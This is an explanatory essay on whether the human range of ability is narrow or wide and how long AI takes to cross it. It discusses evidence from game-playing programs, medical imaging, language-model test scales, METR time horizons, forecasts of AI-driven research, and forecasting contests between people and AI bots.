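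The harmful mutations that make up a person's mutational load may act like the broken fuel tank. Suppose that each person is born with *U* new mutations that slightly impair thinking, and that selection removes a share *s* of all such mutations per generation. The average number per person, *m*, stops changing when *U* = *sm*, so

*m* = *U*/*s*.

If each person is born with one new mutation and selection removes 1% of mutations each generation, people carry 100 on average. If chance alone determines who inherits which mutations, the number per person has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. Roughly one person in 40 will have 80 or fewer, and about as many will have 120 or more.

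Neither *U* nor *s* depends on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so people would differ in intelligence whether improvements were easy or nearly impossible to find. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument about the ten genes. If 99% of people carry a working copy of each gene, about 90% (0.99¹⁰) have the complete set. The other 10% have the same design with at least one broken part.

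Mutational load removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't give a reason to expect a slow crossing. AI could still improve suddenly if someone fixed a programming error that was holding back an otherwise excellent system, much as harmful mutations hold back a person. Most AI progress doesn't happen this way, because engineers don't usually start with an excellent design that only needs repair.

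Alexander thinks this explanation leaves too much out. Whatever makes Einstein different from an average person, the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger to him. He is therefore puzzled that computers took so long to go from weak to excellent human performance at games such as chess.

Grace also notes that her argument would fail if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement. For example, if most harmful mutations simply reduced the number of neurons, engineers could do the opposite by enlarging an artificial network, and variation among people would give some idea of how much that might help. If the mutations instead disrupted thousands of different processes, reversing them would restore the original design without suggesting how to improve it.

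### Talent and practice

People also differ because they have learned different things. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* combines Grace's point about broken parts with the researcher Eric Drexler's distinction between the ability to learn and competence at a task. Magnus Carlsen could beat most people at chess while blindfolded, but he has played for several hours a day since he was five. To compare his talent with other people's, we would need opponents who had practiced as much as he has.

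The history of literacy shows how much of an apparent difference in ability can come from education. Sal Khan, who founded the online school Khan Academy, notes that about 15% of people in Western Europe could read 400 years ago. He suspects an educated person of the time would have guessed that 20 or 30% could learn. In countries with universal schooling, nearly everyone now learns to read.

If practice explains most of the human range, AI could cross it quickly wherever engineers can supply practice cheaply. The Go champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo, the program that beat him, learned far less from each game and needed about 100 million, or 2,000 times as many, to reach his level. Where practice is slow or expensive, a machine that learns so inefficiently could remain below ordinary people for a long time.

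Practice can't be the whole explanation, because some people fail to learn calculus however hard they try. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* attributes this to broken parts. If someone breaks a different random part in each of 100 identical machines, some will stop, others will slow down, and a few will work as before. On this explanation, people with no broken parts would learn at almost the same rate. Nobody can test this directly, since everyone carries some harmful mutations.

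### Borrowed hardware

Alexander suggests that people vary so much at chess because the brain did not evolve to play it. To catch a ball, the brain solves a hard physics problem within milliseconds, but most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a girl with a powerful gaming computer that runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game. It performs only a few operations per second, however fast the computer is.

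Poor chess players may similarly be using a slow, improvised method, while masters have found a way to apply more of the brain's power. Masters often report simply seeing patterns on the board. Yudkowsky himself compares Einstein's use of a hunter's brain for physics to building the fastest car ever made entirely of Jello. If people differ in how well they repurpose their brains, people with similar brains could differ greatly in how well they do physics.

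This theory predicts that the human range will be wide for chess and arithmetic but narrow for abilities that evolution has refined, such as seeing and walking. AI should take longer to reach the human range in these refined abilities, then pass nearly everyone at once. The delay fits Moravec's paradox, which *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* describes as AI's tendency to have the most trouble with what comes most naturally to people. Evolution did not prepare us to multiply large numbers or move piles of dirt, so crude calculators and bulldozers can outdo us at these tasks.

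Alexander's own counterexample is driving. It relies on recognizing objects and moving around them, which people do naturally, yet in 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. This is a fair objection, but driving may not be a good test of natural ability. Many of the worst drivers are drunk or untrained, and humans did not evolve to judge distances at highway speed.

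### Uneven skills

A machine can also have average results without being average at any one skill. Self-driving cars have faster reflexes than people and don't get lost, but in 2017 they were worse at coping with ice or animals in the road. Suppose driving ability is the average of two skills, reflexes and dealing with surprises, and people score between 40 and 60 on each. A car that scores 90 on reflexes and 10 on dealing with surprises averages 50, the middle of the human range.

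If engineers raise the lower score from 10 to 40, the car's average becomes 65 and it beats every person, although it still deals with surprises only as well as the worst driver. If driving is instead only as good as the weaker skill, the car scores 10 before the improvement, far below any person, and 40 after it, at the bottom of the human range. To predict how AI will cross the human range on a job, we therefore need to know whether strength in one part of the job can make up for weakness in another.

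Alexander accepts that AI has uneven skills but finds it surprising that they so often average out to a level within the human range. He would expect most combinations of very high and very low scores to average well above or well below that range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that an obvious mistake doesn't prove an AI lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent result on an IQ test doesn't show it is good at anything else.

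### An enormous human lead

Alexander's last theory is that Yudkowsky's line is wrong and that differences among people are huge. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, the village idiot is far above a chimpanzee but five times as far below Einstein.

An AI that started at zero and gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years, the idiot after 12.5 and Einstein after 50. It would spend three-quarters of that time in the human range. If it instead doubled its score every five years after reaching the chimpanzee's level, it would match the idiot 6.6 years later and Einstein ten years after that. The human range is equally wide in both cases, but crossing it takes 37.5 years in the first and ten in the second.

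The scores are invented, and the evidence for them is weak. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The largest human brain was about as far above the smallest as the smallest was above a chimpanzee's. But brain volume and test scores are only weakly correlated among people, so the men with the largest brains were not necessarily the most intelligent. Alexander also mentions Hsu's estimate of how far human genes could raise intelligence, which assumes that genetic effects keep adding up.

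If the theory were true, steadily improving AI would take a long time to cross the wide human range in scientific planning or political skill. But evolution would also have produced an enormous increase in intelligence within a few million years, which would suggest that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He acknowledged in 2017 that AI didn't seem to work that way, since each improvement in chess programs and self-driving cars had taken a lot of effort.

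### Which tasks do we compare?

Much of the evidence for a wide human range comes from games, exams and contests, which exist because people differ at them. People don't hold contests in things nearly everyone can do, such as recognizing their mother or walking across a room. Exam writers also tend to leave out questions that everyone would answer correctly, because those don't help rank candidates.

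Suppose a test has 100 items, and everyone passes the same 90 easy ones. People score between 90 and 100, so the best person scores only 11% higher than the worst. If the examiner drops the 90 easy items, the same people score between 0 and 10, and the worst seem to have no ability. Suppose also that a chimpanzee can pass 30 of the easy items and none of the hard ones.

| Test | Chimpanzee | Weakest person | Best person | Human range as a share of the distance from chimpanzee to best person |
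|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 items | 30 | 90 | 100 | 14% |
| The ten hard items | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The three minds are the same in both cases, but the full test resembles Yudkowsky's picture, with people close together and well above the chimpanzee, while the short test resembles the everyday picture. An exam writer may also leave out items that nobody can pass. Adding 900 of them to the full test would not change anyone's score, but the human range would then cover only 1% of the possible scores.

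The choice of items also changes how AI progress looks. If an AI learns one item a month, starting with those people find easiest, it will match the weakest person after 90 months and the best after 100. On the short test, it will score zero for the first 90 months and then rise through the human range in the last ten. But if the ten hard items are the easiest for the AI, as arithmetic was for machines, it will match the best person on the short test after ten months while still failing at nearly everything that everyone can do.

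But the full test isn't necessarily the right one. Adding another thousand easy items would make the human range look tiny. To measure how much work separates the weakest person's level from the best person's, we would have to weight each item by the effort needed to build a machine that passes it, and nobody knows that in advance.

Contests between people and machines are even more selective. One of Alexander's commenters observes that we compare people with computers only where both have a realistic chance of winning. People would lose a contest at compiling spreadsheets, and in 2017 computers would have lost one at charming voters, so nobody holds such contests. This selection helps explain why machines with very uneven skills so often seemed to perform at a human level.

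Such selection can also make crossings look slower than they usually are, because a sample taken at a random moment contains too many slow ones. Suppose that AI takes one year to cross the human range on half of all tasks and 40 years on the other half, and that the crossings start at evenly spread dates. At any given moment, 40 of every 41 tasks on which AI is within the human range will be slow ones. The average crossing among them will take 39 years, although the average over all tasks is 20.5. The same effect explains why drivers notice faster traffic in the next lane.

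A list of every completed crossing would avoid this bias, but quick crossings are easy to overlook. Grace acknowledges that she knows the board game cases best and had not investigated arithmetic or poker enough to include them. Her evidence shows that people differ widely at some demanding tasks, but it doesn't show that they do at most of what brains do.

### What could human variation tell us about building AI?

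We learn little from an observation that we would have expected anyway. Suppose we think there is a 95% chance that people would differ as much as they do if smarter machines were easy to build, and a 90% chance if they were hard to build. If we start out undecided, seeing how much people differ raises the probability that smarter machines are easy to build only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

Grace thinks we could learn more from the causes of the variation. If spending more energy on thinking made people much more intelligent, that would suggest machines would also benefit from more resources. If human intelligence were rising quickly because better brain structures were spreading, such improvements would probably not be too hard to discover. We would learn much less about how to improve the underlying design from differences due to schooling or harmful mutations.

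We can't conclude much from the weak correlation between brain volume and test scores. The correlation is about 0.28, so volume accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores, and the other 92% could have many causes. The correlation also comes from people whose brains rarely differ in size by a factor of two, while engineers can make an artificial network ten or a hundred times larger.

Two versions of an AI system provide a cleaner comparison than two people, because engineers know what they changed and how much it cost.

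## How long does AI take to pass from weak to best human performance?

Grace concluded from a handful of games that AI takes decades to go from weak human performance to the best. If the human range is as narrow as Yudkowsky thought, AI should take far less time. We can compare both expectations with recorded crossing times, which measure how long AI takes to go from the bottom of the human range to the top on a given task.

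### Games and medical images

AI Impacts has dated the crossing for several tasks.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years from first attempt to bottom | Years from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays like a beginner | 2006: a program's rating passes the highest human rating | about 0 | 49 |
| Checkers | about 1956: a program beats novices | 1994: a program draws six games with the world champion | about 4 | about 38 |
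| Go | by 1987: programs play better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | under 19 | over 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | 1998: a program could beat a new player | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 0 | about 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy | 1996: a program does slightly worse than eye specialists | 2016: a program matches eye specialists | not applicable | 20, for the top of the range only |
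| Sorting ImageNet photographs | 2012: a program matches an untrained person | 2015: a program matches a trained person | over 14 | 3 |

The chess figure replaces an older AI Impacts estimate that programs took about 40 years to go from an Elo rating of 1300 to one of 2800. That estimate used a chart whose later years were apparently a projection. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts at 800, a beginner's rating, and ends when the program Rybka reached 2902. Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated person at the time, had 2851. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points higher should score a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the game points, so Rybka should have scored 57% against him. Ending the count in 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, would shorten the crossing to 40 years, but one match doesn't show who is stronger overall.

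Chess programs improved at least as fast after passing the best human players as they had before. Their ratings rose about 43 points a year from 800 to 2902, then about 47 points a year over the next 14 years, reaching 3558.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the end of the crossing to 2017, because AlphaGo won all three games of a match that year against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. A new version later beat that AlphaGo in 89 games out of 100. Suppose the older version had only an 11% chance of winning a game against Ke. If strength carries over from one opponent to another, the newer version's odds against him would be (89/11) × (11/89) = 1, or even. But a player with an 11% chance wins three games in a row only about once in 750 attempts, so the newer version was probably better than Ke. The start date is less certain. The first Go program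 dates from 1968 and programs were better than beginners by 1987, so the crossing took between 30 and 49 years.

The checkers and StarCraft endpoints are weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts the endpoint at six draws between the program Chinook and Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer; Chinook never beat him. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, puts it at AlphaStar's 5–0 win over a professional who placed about 13th in that year's championship circuit. A later version could beat 99.8% of players, according to Fortune (2019), but some people were still better. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks this is mostly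 correct. The StarCraft start date also comes from the original game, whereas AlphaStar played its sequel.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) compares programs with specialists on sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they clear. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, sensitivity is the share of those 100 who are caught, and specificity is the share of the other 900 who are cleared.

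| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 specialists | 82% | 95% | 18 | 45 |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% | 12 | 149 |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 3 | 59 |

The first program already missed fewer cases than the specialists, but it raised three times as many false alarms. Programs from 2007 and 2013 raised even more false alarms, so most of the improvement came near the end. Johnson puts the crossing time at about ten years, although the two dates are 20 years apart. The first program was also close to the specialists' level from the start, so a full crossing from weak human performance would have taken longer.

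Progress in image recognition followed the opposite pattern from games. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs needed over 14 years to match an untrained person and then only three to match a trained one. Programmers could write down the rules of chess, and a program that follows them and looks a few moves ahead already plays like a beginner, but nobody could write down rules for recognizing a dog. The contrast fits Scott Alexander's suggestion that the human range is wide for chess and narrow for seeing.

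### Putting people on the same scale as language models

Chess ratings can compare people with programs because the two can play each other. Language models instead take many different tests, and few models take all of them. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind built a common scale, which they call a Rosetta Stone, by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In models of this kind,

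expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If *a* is 1, someone whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and someone one unit above it scores 73%. Two models that never took the same test can then still have comparable abilities.

A 2026 study by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to this scale by treating each group as another model. It took their scores from published papers and used only technical and scientific tests.

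| Group | Ability | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Experts in the subject | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | not yet at the time of the study |
| Top performers | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

AI would therefore take about five years to go from average human performance to top human performance. On this scale, the distance from an average person to an expert is 1.99, the same as from an expert to a top performer. People who picture experts near the top of the human range would underestimate how far the best people are ahead of experts.

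But these positions depend on very little evidence, since most groups have only two to four scores. The level of the top performers comes from a mathematician with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the top player on a geography test. One computer science student, who scored 40% on a mathematics test, helps set the level of the skilled generalists. The lab also left out eight of its 38 tests because people find them easy and AI has found them hard. When it put them back, average people scored above the experts, because average people had mostly taken tests of common sense while experts had taken hard science exams.

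A reader objected that AI can't have passed average people or experts in any ordinary sense, since those people still have jobs. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that its claim covers only accuracy on these closed sets of questions. It added that real work involves ambiguity and long projects, which the tests leave out.

The lab's second study, from around September 2026, models each test-taker as having four abilities instead of one. Each test weights the four differently, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers named the abilities after the tests that depend on them most.

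| Ability | Best AI compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every group | none needed |
| Long tasks, such as software projects | about level with skilled generalists | passes committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | above average people, below experts | reaches experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
| Older question-answering tests | unclear, because the newest models have not taken them | none |

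In a table with a row for every test-taker and a column for every test, only 6% of the cells would contain a score. With so many gaps, very different sets of abilities can explain the same scores. The researchers therefore also assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on older ones.

Even then, only six of ten runs of the calculation gave the results in the table. The other four fit the scores equally well but placed AI below the average person on puzzles and about to pass every group on long tasks. The forecasts are also very uncertain, and some of the 95% intervals for the crossing dates extend to 2035.

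The experts' lead on puzzles is especially doubtful because the study has no expert scores on any of the three tests that define that ability. Their position depends largely on the assumption that they do at least as well as generalists, who scored 98% on one of those tests.

The evidence for AI's lead in science has a different weakness. The tests reward knowing many facts, and people score poorly on them. Skilled generalists scored 22% on a hard four-option science exam, below the 25% expected from guessing. On a chemistry test, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Taken at face value, the results put every model since 2023 above every group of people in science, so AI would have crossed the whole human range at least a year before it passed the experts in the lab's first study.

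### Longer tasks and paid work

The evaluation group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

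*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the earlier data to allow for differences in how fast people work and how often they fail. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift the date at which AI reaches a given level by only about four months.

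Forecasters have found it hard to keep up. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Two months later, a new model raised the estimated horizon from about five hours to about 12 (95% interval 5.3 to 66). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) therefore called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original guess, though METR changed the tasks in the meantime.

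A time horizon doesn't show where AI falls within the human range, since a weak programmer and an excellent one can both work for 27 hours. METR's direct comparisons between models and people are more useful here. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same coding and optimization tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much worse results on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

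Work inside companies is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months. The delay may be longer, since Naam finds that the gap is growing.

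Progress has also sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). AI has improved two to three times as fast on these measures since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can use the results for training. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

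METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a single developer in more depth. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

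Freelance projects give a broader picture of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents do a real project at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

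A score of 41.3% may be closer to the professional level than it sounds. If two equally good designers do the same project and a judge always picks a winner, each wins half the time, so a typical professional might score only about 50%. But the score doesn't measure how bad the failures are. An AI's failed project may be unusable, whereas a client can still use the work of a designer who narrowly loses.

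### Hard problems and easy questions

Models that prove famous theorems still make mistakes that a child would notice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it is to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

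The five best of 18 models were right on 96 to 98% of single attempts. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Chance could explain most of this drop. If errors are independent, a model that is right 96% of the time gets four answers in a row right about 85% of the time (0.96⁴), and a model that is right 98% of the time does so about 92% of the time.

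These five models could solve every group of related questions at least once, so their main problem was reliability. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

This doesn't prove that AI is below the human range on simple tasks. People also miscount mugs when they hurry, and a fair comparison would give ordinary people credit only if they answered every version correctly too. The exam also makes AI look weaker than it is, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

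### When has AI crossed the human range?

For a single task such as chess, AI passes the human range when a machine first plays better than every person. The date is harder to set for a whole job. If AI only has to beat the best people at some part of the job, calculators passed the human range in accounting decades ago. If it has to be better at every part, a machine that does nearly all of the work could stay "within the human range" for years because it sometimes misreads a picture.

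AI can also take much longer to cross the human range for a whole job than for any one of its skills. Suppose a job needs ten skills and AI takes five years to cross the range on each, but it starts on a new skill only every two years. It starts on the last skill in year 18 and finishes in year 23. The measured crossing time would then be five years for each skill but 23 years for the job.

AI's remaining weak skills matter less if people can make up for them. If a person can check the mugs in a few seconds, AI's errors there do little harm. But if AI can write the code for any research experiment and can't tell which experiments are worth running, a few people would have to make all of those choices. AI could then be better than the best programmers and still speed up research only a little.

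### Turning human variation into a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, builds the width of the human range into its predictions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding at an AI company. The forecasters estimate when this will happen by extending METR's trend. In the second, AI improves its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

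The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7, which means getting 3.7 times as much progress out of the same experiments. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.5. The taste of AI rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, so

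years from median to best researcher = 3.1 ÷ standard deviations gained per year.

An AI that gained one standard deviation a year would take about three years, and one that gained three would take about one.

In this forecast, a wider human range makes AI progress faster. Suppose the best researchers had a taste of 10 instead of 3.7, closer to the gap that Shockley found between scientists. AI would still have to advance 3.1 standard deviations, but each one would multiply its taste by 2.1, so it would contribute more to research at every point along the way, including research on improving AI. A wide range took AI longer to cross in Grace's games, but this model fixes how fast AI moves through the human distribution, so a wider range only increases how much taste AI gains with each step.

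Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Better taste produces more from each experiment, but discoveries get harder because the easiest come first. In the model, taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute, and *β* measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If *m* is greater than *β*, better taste alone can make progress faster and faster. This happens in 38% of simulations with the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters.

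The forecasters also use the human range to define their later milestones. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is ahead of the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. How good that is depends on the scale used to measure the gap. If we measure it in standard deviations, the AI is 3.1 + 6.2 = 9.3 above the median, which makes its taste 3.7³ ≈ 51 times the median. If we measure the gap in taste itself, the AI's taste is 3.7 + 2 × 2.7 = 9.1 times the median.

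The evidence for these settings is thin. A survey with 12 responses suggests that, among human researchers, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about the same factor. No one has observed a researcher nine standard deviations above the median, so extending the rule beyond the human range is a guess, though the model caps taste. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its settings and that the others are based on intuition. Lifland also uses his judgment to adjust the model's output, raising the chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of fully automated coding from 43% to 60%.

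METR's November results provide a rough check on the forecast. The models matched or beat skilled people at coding but failed to design a useful test for AI, which is largely a matter of research taste. The second stage of the forecast may therefore start from a low level of taste. But the forecast depends far more on how quickly taste improves, which one task can't show.

### Comparing the two expectations with the record

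Yudkowsky's original picture doesn't fit any of these crossings. The shortest took three years and ended at the level of a trained person, not the best possible one. Grace's "decades" fits the games well, but on technical tests language models went from average human performance to expert performance in about three years. Grace had warned that general intelligence might behave differently. AI Impacts also noted that past crossing times would be a poorer guide if progress came from a very different source. That is roughly what happened when developers switched from building a separate program for each game to training general models on human writing.

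A narrow human range looks more plausible if we compare the time AI takes to cross it with the time AI took to reach it. The field got its name at a workshop in 1956, and it took 66 years to produce models that outperformed average people on technical tests. If the forecast for 2027 is right, going from there to the level of top performers will take five more years, or about 7% of the total.

But the recent crossings are a biased sample. Capable language models are only a few years old, so any crossing they have completed must have been short. Slower crossings, perhaps including the one for research judgment, are unfinished and therefore left out of the average.

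The short crossings also took an enormous growth in resources. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, which multiplies it by 100,000 in five years. If computers doubled in power every two years during the 49 years that chess programs needed, they became about 24 million times as powerful, and the programs improved too. The chess crossing took about ten times as many years as the recent one, but only about one and a half times as many tenfold increases in computing.

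So the human range may be about as wide as Grace thought, with engineers now moving through it much faster. That pace depends on continued spending and on better algorithms. If effective compute doubled only every two years, it would take 33 years to grow by a factor of 100,000.

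## Are there ceilings that would hold AI near human performance?

More computing and better algorithms would stop helping if AI reached the limit of what a task allows. In chess, that limit is perfect play, and nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. According to the ceiling claim, people are already close to such limits on many tasks, so AI would match them and then improve little. Another proposed limit comes from training, because a system that learns by copying people may end up no better than they are.

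### Randomness in the world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) defend a version of the ceiling claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely, but they expect it to far outperform people on relatively few real-world tasks, as it has in chess. They argue that in many other areas outcomes are partly random and people already perform close to the irreducible error, the error that even a perfect predictor would make.

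"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how irreducible error works. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is *q* and a forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

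*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)².

On the right-hand side, *q*(1 − *q*) is the irreducible error and (*f* − *q*)² is the error added by the forecaster's own mistake. If an event has a 70% chance, the best expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 80% gets 0.22. One who knows nothing and says 50% gets 0.25, so on events like this even a perfect forecaster can't do much better than an ignorant one.

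The limit depends on what forecasters can find out. Suppose a new poll lets them divide these events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 45% chance. The best expected score then falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. Narayanan and Kapoor also explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that irreducible error isn't fixed and that better polling can lower it. They claim that a trained team with simple tools can extract nearly everything the available information contains, because forecasting doesn't reward huge amounts of computation as chess does.

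We can't directly check whether forecasters have reached the limit of accuracy, because we see whether an event happened but not how likely it was. Forecasters with an average score of 0.21 might be as accurate as possible, or they might all be missing the same clue. If anyone reliably does better, 0.21 was not the limit. If people and machines score the same, both may still be short of the limit.

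Games could provide a cleaner test. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying forecasts of Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Researchers can replay a saved game many times and count how often each outcome follows, so they could estimate the irreducible error and see how far people and machines are from it.

### Forecasting contests

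The closest match to the first prediction is a contest on the platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's scores against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Period | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
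| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is tiny. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

A tie is compatible with the prediction, which is only that AI will not do meaningfully better. The bots closed a 20-point gap with the professionals in about a year. The resulting tie could mean that both teams have reached a ceiling, or that the bots are about to overtake the professionals. If the score stays near zero for several years while AI models improve, the ceiling claim will look much stronger. A clear lead for the bots would refute it for these questions.

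AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. Each season has about fifty questions, many of them about elections and wars, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and an AI came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

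Luck could explain why AIs took the top two places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted five AIs among the ten leaders in August. If all ten had been equally good, AIs would have had a two-in-nine chance of taking both places.

Fifty questions are also too few to separate good forecasters reliably. Suppose two people forecast 50 events that each have a 70% chance of happening. One always says 70% and the other always says 80%. The second person scores better if 38 or more of the events happen, and the chance of that is 22%. It would take about 350 questions to reduce that chance to 2%.

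Small differences in accuracy can still be valuable. Suppose a prediction market prices an event at 80% when its true chance is 70%. Someone who knows this can spend 20 cents on a contract that pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen. The contract pays 30 cents on average, a 50% return, although the two forecasts differ by only 0.01 in expected Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would count as meaningful.

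The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) explains that always answering 50% earns 50 points on the benchmark, while perfect forecasts would earn 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and ordinary language models just over 61.

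Harford points out that ordinary people and ordinary language models are much nearer to guessing than to perfection at forecasting. But nobody can reach an index of 100 when events are partly random, so this gap doesn't show that there is much room to improve. Before adjusting for difficulty, the index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). On events with a 70% chance, a forecaster who knew that probability would average a Brier score of 0.21, which converts to an index of 54.

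The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems have answered later questions, which weakens the comparison. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with an old measurement of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the result.

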